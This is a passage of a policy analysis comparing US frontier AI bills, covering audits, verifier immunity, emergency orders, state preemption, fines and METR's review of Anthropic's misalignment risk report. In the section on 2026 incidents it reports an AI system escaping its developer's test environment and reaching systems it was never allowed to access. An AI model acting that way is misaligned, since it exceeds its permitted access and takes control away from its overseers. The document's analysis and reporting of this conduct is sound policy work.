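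A developer that skipped its audit for a year could therefore owe up to $365 million, compared with probably $1 million in Illinois. The federal maximum is serious for most companies, but it is about 1.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion. For the June draft, Parshall suggested a daily maximum of $1 million or 0.1 percent of annual revenue, whichever is greater.

None of these penalties clearly applies to a developer whose safeguards are inadequate. The developer would have to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to the recommended corrections, but it could apparently answer that it planned to do nothing. The IVO would then give an unfavorable opinion, and the developer would have met all of section 5's requirements once it sent the opinion to the Under Secretary and published the redacted report. Bullock found the same weakness in the June draft, where it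 was "not entirely clear" what would happen if a developer's safeguards were inadequate.

The Under Secretary might be able to fill the gap. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This could let the Under Secretary order a developer to make corrections, but the mention of licenses suggests that the clause is about IVOs. Either way, breaking these rules isn't among the violations that carry fines. Bullock preferred a clear provision in the statute, warning that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language. One sentence requiring developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations, or to persuade the Under Secretary that they were unnecessary, would be enough.

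Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is half right for the top tier, where an IVO would do its own analysis but the company would make the decision unless the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

### Redactions and public records

The two tiers also differ in how much of the reports the government and the public could see.

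| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on redactions | For the permitted purposes | "Only to the extent reasonably necessary" for the permitted purposes |
| Under Secretary | Probably gets the full report | Gets the full report directly from the IVO |
| Attorney General | Gets the redacted report | Gets the full report and supporting materials on request |
| Review of excessive redactions | No special procedure | Under Secretary decides within 30 days of a request |

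The FRONTIER Act would probably give the Under Secretary the unredacted audit report, but two clauses in section 4 set different rules. One gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the report with the developer's redactions. The other requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A developer can obey both by sending the full text, but it could argue that the first clause prevails because it was written specifically for audit reports.

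In both tiers, developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category includes a company's safeguards, so it could cover much of an IVO report, which is largely about whether those safeguards work. A developer could reasonably hide how a filter detects dangerous questions, since an attacker could use that information. But if it also hid the finding that the filter often fails, the public would learn little from the report. In the top tier, an official could ask the Under Secretary to review that redaction.

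Section 5 exempts IVO reports and supporting materials received by the Under Secretary from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The exemption doesn't mention compliance audits, though FOIA's ordinary protection for trade secrets would cover much of what a developer would redact from them. The exemption doesn't cover state records laws either. State attorneys general could opt in to receive IVO reports. One clause suggests they would get the full versions, but another has the developer send them redacted ones. If they got the full versions, someone might be able to request those under a state's own records law.

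### Immunity for verifiers

Only people who suffered serious physical injury, and the families of those who died, could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, and only for willful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack, for example, could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. Injured people and families would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's rules would not be liable. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and even extreme carelessness doesn't meet it.

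Some liability protection makes practical sense because an IVO might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could cause billions in damage. Few firms would accept that risk or find an insurer who would. The shield is also better designed than the one in the 2025 version of SB 813, which protected developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims could still sue the developer.

But the immunity removes one of the ordinary reasons for an assessor to be careful, and its customers may prefer that it not be careful. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, supports the federal bill. In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, calls for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". However, an IVO that missed an obvious danger would be held accountable mainly by losing its license.

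The bill is also lenient toward dishonest IVOs. It forbids them to make knowing misrepresentations but fines only developers. The Attorney General could still seek a court order, the Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's license, and general laws against lying to the government might apply. SB 1047 would have fined auditors directly. Instead of giving IVOs immunity, Congress could cap their liability at some multiple of their fees, with no cap for deliberate falsehoods. This would keep most of the benefit of immunity and still deter careless work.

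Compliance auditors get no immunity under the bill. Their risk is smaller, because they don't vouch for a model's safety.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit.

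The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case and would bear the burden of proof. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. They couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

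A violation could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill loosely defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A model that might help a terrorist in five years presents a risk today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could suspend it. A court would probably require something more urgent, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing. But a developer might have to wait more than a month for a court to consider the question.

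Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors wrote it after the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable, which Bullock criticized as an improvised response with no due process for the company. The new procedure would be clearer and fairer, but it might not prevent similar restrictions, since officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as espionage risk.

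The Secretary might have trouble knowing when to use the power. The bill does not provide for government evaluation of models, and Parshall notes that it does not let officials demand documents when they investigate an incident. Officials could order an extra IVO assessment of a very large developer. For other developers, they would depend on the developers' own reports, tips from the public and whatever CAISI learned from its voluntary tests.

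### What changed from the June draft

The Great American AI Act would have placed the heavier duties on a single tier, which a separate *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes as frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describe how the Act's audits would have worked.

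| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges adequacy | A licensed IVO, at every large developer | A licensed IVO, at very large developers only |
| Who checks compliance | The same IVO | An auditor who needs no license |
| How often | Every six months for both | Yearly for compliance, at least every six months for adequacy |
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
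| Expiry of the audit rules | After three years | None |

The IVO's role was otherwise similar. It would have had immunity and access to unredacted materials, and CAISI could have ordered extra audits. The draft let developers impose reasonable "access limitations" on an IVO, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows only narrowly tailored protocols and confidentiality terms.

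Mid-sized companies gained the most from the change. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have faced an adequacy assessment twice a year under the draft, but would need only a yearly compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act. A company with the same AI spending but $20 million in yearly revenue would have had no duties under the draft, which applied only to companies with at least $50 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require it to have an audit because its revenue over three years is $60 million.

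Industry had objected to the draft's audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, quoted by ArcaMax, said that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. The sponsors may have confined IVOs to the top tier in response to such complaints, although the companies in that tier have the most valuable secrets. The split also leaves IVOs with fewer potential clients. Under the draft, an IVO could have served every large developer, which would have made it easier to build a business that didn't depend on one or two clients.

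## Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act's path through Congress

The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to undergo outside audits under federal law. In exchange, it would prevent states from imposing their own audits, a displacement of state law known as preemption. Congress had already rejected limits on state AI laws twice in 2025, when supporters offered little federal regulation in return.

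### Why preemption needed a trade

The first attempt in 2025 to preempt state AI laws was part of a large budget bill and failed in the Senate 99–1, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a bill it has to pass. PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) reports that Republican leaders gave up on this in early December, despite intense pressure from the White House.

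President Trump then turned to executive power, writing that there must be "only One Rulebook", MeriTalk reported. His December 2025 order, which called for the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws, also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

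Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. He is probably right about the president, who can send federal lawyers to court but can't repeal a state law by order. Still, the administration has had some success without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. In Utah, a frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Utah voters don't seem to have minded the bill, since its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator.

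Developers have less reason to accept federal audits in exchange for preemption if the administration can get rid of state laws without requiring anything from them in return. A federal statute would give them much more security, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore support from both parties. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

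Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that included preemption before he persuaded Representative Lori Trahan, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). In a joint op-ed quoted by DLA Piper, the two wrote that AI policy can only be "built to last if it's written by both parties".

The trade would give developers one set of rules and people who worry about catastrophic risk a nationwide audit requirement. So far only Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, so the trade would mainly protect developers from laws that other states might pass later.

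### The June draft's freeze

Section 121 of the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could apparently still regulate how people use or deploy AI, Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

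The difference between development and deployment isn't always clear. An Illinois auditor will check, for example, whether a developer tested a model as promised before releasing it. The testing looks like development, but the developer does it to decide whether to deploy the model. A court would probably have had to decide whether the audit concerned development or deployment.

The freeze also covered subjects that the federal audits would not have covered. For example, a state law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on regulates development but has little to do with catastrophic risk. The draft would probably have blocked such a law without creating a federal equivalent.

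### What section 9 would displace

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but permanent. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all connected with catastrophic risk:

- what developers disclose about the risks, their safety practices and their tests;
- audits, assessments and certification by outsiders, including any duty to give them access to a model or its weights;
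- reports to governments about safety incidents.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | New obligations on developers in the three areas |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| A state audit for catastrophic risk | Probably displaced | Displaced, unless "new" protects older laws |
| A state law on disclosing copyrighted training data | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
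| A state duty to build in a way to shut a model down | Probably displaced | Probably survives |

The last row is strange because a state could not make a developer hire an auditor, but it could apparently require the developer to take reasonable care or forbid it to release a dangerous model, since section 9 doesn't list safety standards among the three areas. SB 1047 included such duties, and industry fought them much harder than it fought the audit. Developers would argue that the federal law preempts these state duties by implication, since Congress had set up its own system for judging safeguards. They might win, but the text of section 9 supports their argument less than the June draft would have.

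Section 9 would also let states protect children, decide which AI systems their own agencies buy, and pass general laws that don't single out AI developers. States could still regulate businesses and people who use AI, for instance through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. But they could not use those laws to impose substantive obligations on developers about training, evaluating or releasing a model.

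California's two laws on approving auditors would probably survive, because SB 813 is voluntary for developers and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The whistleblower protections in the state frontier laws would probably survive too, since section 9 covers reports by a developer and doesn't mention those by its employees. The Michigan bill and the attempt to restore New York's audit clause would be preempted in their current form.

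#### The word "new"

The bill doesn't define a "new" obligation. The term could mean one that a state creates after the Act passes, in which case the Illinois audit would survive because Illinois enacted it in July 2026. It could also mean any obligation beyond those in the federal Act. The Act would then preempt the Illinois requirement to check a developer's public statements, but might allow a state copy of the federal audit.

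The word "enforce" suggests that section 9 also covers existing laws, but doesn't prove it, because a state could also try to enforce a law it passed later. The sponsors' intention is clearer, since a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Judges differ in how much weight they give such summaries, so the sponsors would do better to name the three laws in the bill.

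### The Illinois audit if the Act passed before 2028

If the sponsors' reading is correct, enacting the bill before January 2028 would prevent the Illinois audit requirement from taking effect. Section 9 has no delayed effective date, so states would lose their powers on the day the president signed the bill. Most of the federal duties that replace the state ones would start later.

Suppose the president signed the FRONTIER Act on April 1, 2027:

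- April 1, 2027: States can no longer enforce their own rules in the three areas. Frontier developers have to publish federal reports on new models.
- By September 28, 2027: The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets up a way for developers to report safety incidents.
- January 1, 2028: Large developers would have started retaining auditors in Illinois, but the requirement is no longer enforceable.
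- April 1, 2028: Large developers must have a published framework and retain an auditor under federal law.

The federal audit requirement would start only three months later than Illinois's, and the federal auditor would have better access. California has required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them since January 2026, and here the Act would leave a worse gap, a year in which no state could enforce such a duty and the federal one had not begun. During that year, a developer could drop an inconvenient commitment without facing a state or federal penalty, though most would probably leave their frameworks online, if only to avoid bad publicity. The sponsors could close the gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin.

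The FRONTIER Act would leave some developers with no required audit. Section 9 protects AI developers of any size from state audit requirements, but the federal audit applies only to those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Illinois would require an audit of a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that trained a frontier model and spent $900 million on AI development in that time. The FRONTIER Act would not require an audit of that company and would prevent any state from requiring one.

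In return, state attorneys general who opted in to the federal system could sue for its much larger penalties. But they could not sue over violations for which the US attorney general was already suing the same company, and a later federal lawsuit would put a state's case on hold. A US attorney general friendly to the industry could take over a case this way and ask for a small penalty.

### Supporters and opponents

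The same six representatives, three Republicans and three Democrats, backed the June draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. They gave somewhat different reasons. In his office's announcement, Congressman Jay Obernolte stressed clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the draft so that the group could develop a better bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but wanted a bill that this Congress could pass and the president would sign.

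Other House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The title slightly overstates the draft's effect. A state law on how landlords or employers use AI to screen people would probably have survived, because it doesn't regulate model development. But the critics had reason to worry about where courts would draw the line, and the exceptions in section 9 partly address that concern.

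One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the July bill was better but still wanted critical changes. NetChoice, a trade association, attacked the draft for its audits. A single amendment could hardly have satisfied all of these groups, since stronger audits would have pleased the safety groups and made the bill worse for NetChoice.

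ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that state legislators had continued to regulate AI after Trump told them not to. If Congress passed a statute overriding state AI laws, state officials could no longer rely on the easy argument against his December order, that only Congress can override state laws. They would have to argue that states should keep the power to regulate AI, for example because states have acted faster than Congress.

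The White House wants preemption but has been less consistent about the federal rules that would come with it. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and opposed any "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would license verifiers and write rules on frameworks, which seems to closely resemble what the White House had opposed. Zweifel-Keegan mentioned a rumor that the White House and Obernolte had worked together on priorities for the June draft, but it was unclear how closely. Trump's June order on AI security and his September accord with AI companies moved him closer to the bill's position, although both are voluntary for developers.

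In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that the company supported the bill's proposal for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. CBS described the company as supporting "parts of" the bill, so Lehane's statement shouldn't be read as approval of every section.

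The other large developers' positions are less clear. In June, Anthropic proposed compulsory evaluations with a broad right of access for evaluators, so it presumably doesn't object to the principle. Google, Meta and xAI signed the September accord, which includes an outside auditor, but a company that hires an auditor voluntarily may still oppose fines of $1 million a day. xAI has also sued Colorado to challenge a state AI law.

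### The AI incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 made federal legislation more urgent. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at finding weaknesses in software, and Trahan cited its abilities as her reason for supporting the June draft. Then AI agents started attacking real systems. The week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's test environment and reached systems it was never supposed to access, according to the bill's co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican.

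Obernolte and Trahan had published their proposal for audits seven weeks before that incident, so it can't explain most of the bill. But it gave supporters a better argument for passing the bill, because they could cite a real case of a model escaping its developer's control, which had been hypothetical before the summer. In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal used similar incidents to press for a vote on their own testing bill.

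Houchin said that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to tell the public about it. An escape from a test environment would probably count as a loss of control, which a developer would have to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The report would be confidential, though state attorneys general who opted in could receive it. The Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress and the president would contain only anonymized, combined information about incidents.

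The incidents also strengthened the case for a broader right of access than a yearly audit provides. If a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, an auditor who arrives months later can only establish what went wrong. The bill gives licensed verifiers a continuing role at the largest companies and covers models in internal use, so a verifier would have a better chance of noticing weak safeguards before they lead to harm.

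### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19, 2026, Trahan published a new section-by-section summary that called for "floor preemption". Under this approach, federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in force. The federal minimum wage works this way, since states may set a higher one. The July version of section 9 works more like a ceiling in the three areas it covers.

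Audits are harder to compare than minimum wages, which are single numbers. The Illinois audit has a broader scope, but the federal one gives the auditor better access. If courts compared the laws point by point, a developer would have to follow the stricter rule on each point. If courts compared the laws as a whole, someone would have to decide which audit protects people more, and the answer could depend on whether that person cared more about scope or access.

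Illinois law already offers a partial solution to duplicate audits, because it accepts compliance with an equivalent federal measure. If the state's emergency agency designated the FRONTIER Act as equivalent, a developer might need only one audit. The agency would have to find that the federal audit covers risk assessments and incident reporting about as well as the state's, which is doubtful for incident reporting under the July text.

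A federal floor would be better for outside access, because states could require more access while federal officials were still building their system. But developers would lose much of what they were supposed to get in exchange for federal audits, since they could still face a stricter law in any state. Some Republicans and companies that supported the July bill to get a single national standard would probably withdraw their support.

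### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space and Technology Committee on July 23. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action, and the bill had gained no new sponsors. Four of the six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither Obernolte nor Trahan leads the committee. By late November the bill hadn't become law, and its supporters were rewriting the preemption clause.

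The main negotiations in the Senate concerned a different bill, by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account of the draft, which relied on information from two Senate aides and other people close to the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

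The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so no one could tell whether the Illinois audit would survive. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a summer committee session to amend and vote on AI legislation, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The talks later stalled.

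Supporters of preemption could again try to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Scalise did in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would be a poor candidate for a last-minute addition because its two lead sponsors may no longer want the same preemption clause.

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and any Senate bill on the subject, with new numbers and new committee referrals.

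Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. The House is now more likely to pass a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place, because a united majority there can pass a bill without the other party. Enacting one will be harder because Senate Republicans can still block most bills that have fewer than 60 votes. Trump could also veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

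Republicans and developers who want a national standard will also have less time to bargain. If Congress passes nothing by January 2028, Illinois will start requiring large developers to hire auditors. After that, a bill like the July version would end an audit requirement already in force, and Democrats would probably find that harder to vote for than a bill blocking a requirement that had not yet taken effect.

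## What each bill would require of the same three developers

Four of the main bills, in their final or latest versions, require developers to give an outside reviewer access: SB 1047, Illinois SB 315, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) and the FRONTIER Act. This section compares how they would apply to three hypothetical developers. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. A is a mid-sized company, B is one of the largest, and C is a startup that spends far more than it earns.

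| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $600 million | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | $1.2 billion | $35 billion | $150 million |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $4 billion | $60 billion | $2 billion |
| Reviewer under SB 1047 | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor |
| Reviewer under Illinois SB 315 | Auditor | Auditor | None |
| Reviewer under S. 2938 | Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department |
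| Reviewer under the FRONTIER Act | Auditor | Auditor and IVO | Auditor |

### Why the bills cover different developers

SB 1047 and S. 2938 cover all three developers because neither bill has a revenue test. If C had spent only $90 million on computing power, SB 1047 would have exempted it, but S. 2938 would still cover it.

The Illinois threshold is based only on revenue in the previous calendar year. A is over the $500 million threshold but probably crossed it recently, since its revenue has averaged $400 million over three years. If its revenue fell by a fifth next year, to $480 million, A would no longer count as a large frontier developer, however capable its model was. C is far below the threshold but would still have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. It could not be fined under section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly text for neglecting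 either duty, because that section's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

The FRONTIER Act counts money over 36 months and recalculates on the first day of each month, so one bad year would matter less to A. C is in the large tier because it has three times the required revenue and twice the required AI spending. Including C makes sense if the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

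The June draft of the federal bill set a $500 million revenue threshold, which would have exempted C from the audit and required A to have an IVO. A would need more than four times its current 36-month revenue and two and a half times its current AI spending to reach the July bill's top tier.

### What if B bought C?

If B bought C and ran it as a direct subsidiary, C would need an auditor under the Illinois bill. The bill would count the two developers' revenue together because its definition of an affiliate covers both direct and indirect control.

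The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates' revenue, but the House text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, so C would stay in the lower tier and need no IVO even though its parent has $20 billion in yearly revenue.

B might also use this wording to avoid its own IVO by moving its AI development into a direct subsidiary that earned very little. The subsidiary would meet the top tier's spending test but not its revenue test. A court would probably resist this reading, since it defeats the purpose of counting affiliates. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or indirectly", as Illinois did.

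SB 1047 had no revenue test to avoid, but it did address the use of subsidiaries to escape penalties. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a court would have held affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would have frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages.

### What 30 days of refusal would cost

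In this scenario, each developer refuses its reviewer all access for 30 days. The bill's requirements are fully in force, this is the developer's first violation, and the refusal neither harms anyone nor creates an imminent threat. The percentages show the fine as a share of last year's revenue.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No fine | No fine | No fine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million (0.17%) | Up to $1 million (0.005%) | No audit required |
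| S. 2938 | At least $30 million (5%) | At least $30 million (0.15%) | At least $30 million (30%) |
| FRONTIER Act, refusing the auditor | Up to $30 million (5%) | Up to $30 million (0.15%) | Up to $30 million (30%) |
| FRONTIER Act, refusing the IVO | No IVO required | Up to $30 million (0.15%) | No IVO required |

Both federal figures come from multiplying 30 days by $1 million a day, but $1 million is the minimum daily fine in S. 2938 and the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. The difference matters most to C. If C honestly believed that the reviewer had asked for more than the law allowed, a court that disagreed could impose a small fine under the FRONTIER Act but would have to impose at least $30 million under S. 2938.

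B could owe up to $60 million under the FRONTIER Act if it refused both its auditor and its IVO. Very large developers have to meet the requirements of both tiers, and the two rights of access are in separate sections with separate penalties.

Some of these totals could change with a court's interpretation:

- The FRONTIER Act requires "timely" access. If a developer stalled instead of refusing, a court might allow it a week to arrange the visit and count only the other 23 days, for a maximum of $23 million.
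- The penalty is up to $1 million "per violation per day", in the words of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If a court treated withholding logs and blocking interviews as two violations, the maximum for refusing one reviewer would double to $60 million.
- Under the U.S. Senate text of S. 2938, a developer that kept selling access to its model during the refusal would also violate the bar on deployment. If a court fined it separately for that, the minimum would rise to $60 million.

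The Illinois figure may be too high. Section 25 penalizes a developer that fails to have an audit performed, but it doesn't list refusing access as a separate violation. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If A refused its auditor access in March, granted it in April and received a proper report that autumn, the Attorney General would struggle to identify a violation that carries a fine. The $1 million fine would be more likely if A's refusal prevented a proper audit altogether.

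If a developer had refused access under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order access and to make the developer pay the state's legal fees. If the refusal had created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty for a model that cost just over $100 million would have been a little more than $10 million, or about 10 percent of C's yearly revenue and 1.7 percent of A's.

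### The same fine for a startup and a giant

At $1 million per day of refusal, the fine would reach 1 percent of yearly revenue after one day for C, six days for A and 200 days for B. A month's fine would be $30 million, which B earns in about 13 hours, so B might consider it a modest price for keeping a reviewer out.

C is less vulnerable to a $30 million fine than its revenue alone would suggest. It spends about $670 million a year on AI development, nearly all of which must come from investors or lenders, and the fine would equal about 4.5 percent of that. This would be a serious expense, but it probably wouldn't ruin a company that can raise money on this scale.

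Parshall's proposal would raise the maximum daily penalty to 0.1 percent of a developer's annual revenue when that amount exceeds $1 million. This would affect only B, whose maximum penalty for refusing one reviewer would rise to $20 million a day, or $600 million for the month, which is 3 percent of its annual revenue.

B would have more to fear from a ban on deployment than from the current fines. S. 2938 would ban it from deploying its model until it complied. If all of B's revenue came from that model, 30 days off the market would cost it about $1.6 billion, more than 50 times the minimum fine. A would lose about $49 million. C would lose about $8 million, much less than the fine. The ban therefore puts the most pressure on companies with many customers and none on a developer that uses a model only internally.

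The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. A company that disobeyed could be held in contempt of court, which is harder to treat as a business expense. Neither the Illinois Act nor S. 2938 mentions injunctions for refusing access, so officials would have to rely on general law to get one.

### Who would tell the government?

Officials can act on a developer's refusal to give access only if they know about it. Under S. 2938, they would know immediately because the Energy Department would be the reviewer.

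Under the FRONTIER Act, B's IVO could refer any violation of the verification rules directly to the Attorney General. The compliance auditors at all three developers, which could bind them to confidentiality, would have no such express power. As in Illinois, the government might not learn that a developer had refused an auditor access until the audit report described what the auditor had been able to review, or failed to appear.

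SB 1047 might have handled this better. Its whistleblower rules covered contractors who assess the risk of critical harm, and would have barred developers from preventing them from reporting violations to the Attorney General. The rules might also have protected auditors, although an auditor's main job would have been to assess compliance rather than risk.

Few developers would refuse access outright when they could slow the work instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, all three could admit their auditors but forbid them to take notes or copies. If this delayed an audit by 30 days, the developer would probably owe nothing, because the bill allows such restrictions. B would risk more by treating its IVO this way, because the rules for restricting an IVO are stricter.

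### The four bills side by side

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have read the full audit report but could rarely have fined a developer for obstructing the audit. The Illinois Act lets the state's Attorney General fine a developer that prevents an audit, but gives the Attorney General no right to the full report.

S. 2938 would require the deepest access and give developers the least control over it. The Energy Department could demand weights and training data, and developers would have no right to set security terms. The private reviewers in the other bills would have weaker claims to such material, and the Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict how reviewers handle what they see.

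As things stand, Illinois law would require A and B to hire auditors from 2028, and C would not have to give access to any outside reviewer.

| | SB 1047 | Illinois SB 315 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act: audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | A, B and C | A and B | A, B and C | A, B and C | B |
| Reviewer | Auditor the developer hires | Auditor the developer hires | Energy Department | Auditor the developer hires | Licensed IVO the developer hires |
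| Access | Necessary unredacted materials | All reasonably necessary materials | Necessary materials on request, including code, training data and weights | Reasonably necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same as for the audit |
| Confidentiality limits | None in the text; left to contracts | Security protocols set by the developer | Classified testing; developer can't set terms | Security protocols set by the developer | Reasonable, narrowly tailored limits set by the developer |
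| Who sees the unredacted report, besides the reviewer and developer | Attorney General, on request | Nobody by right | Not specified | Probably the Under Secretary | Under Secretary; Attorney General on request |
| Penalty for a 30-day refusal | None without harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million, possibly nothing | At least $30 million | Up to $30 million | Up to $30 million |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | In a Senate committee | Not enacted; referred to two House committees | Not enacted; referred to two House committees |

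## Whether the access offered is enough to judge a model's safety

Most of the bills assume that an outsider who sees a developer's unredacted documents will reach better conclusions than the public can. They also assume that independent auditors exist and have standards to apply, and that developers can give them access without losing valuable secrets. Several outside reviews from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on these assumptions. The best documented are by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models and usually publishes the terms of its access.

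### What METR learned from an unredacted report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Three METR staff members then reviewed the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

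Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

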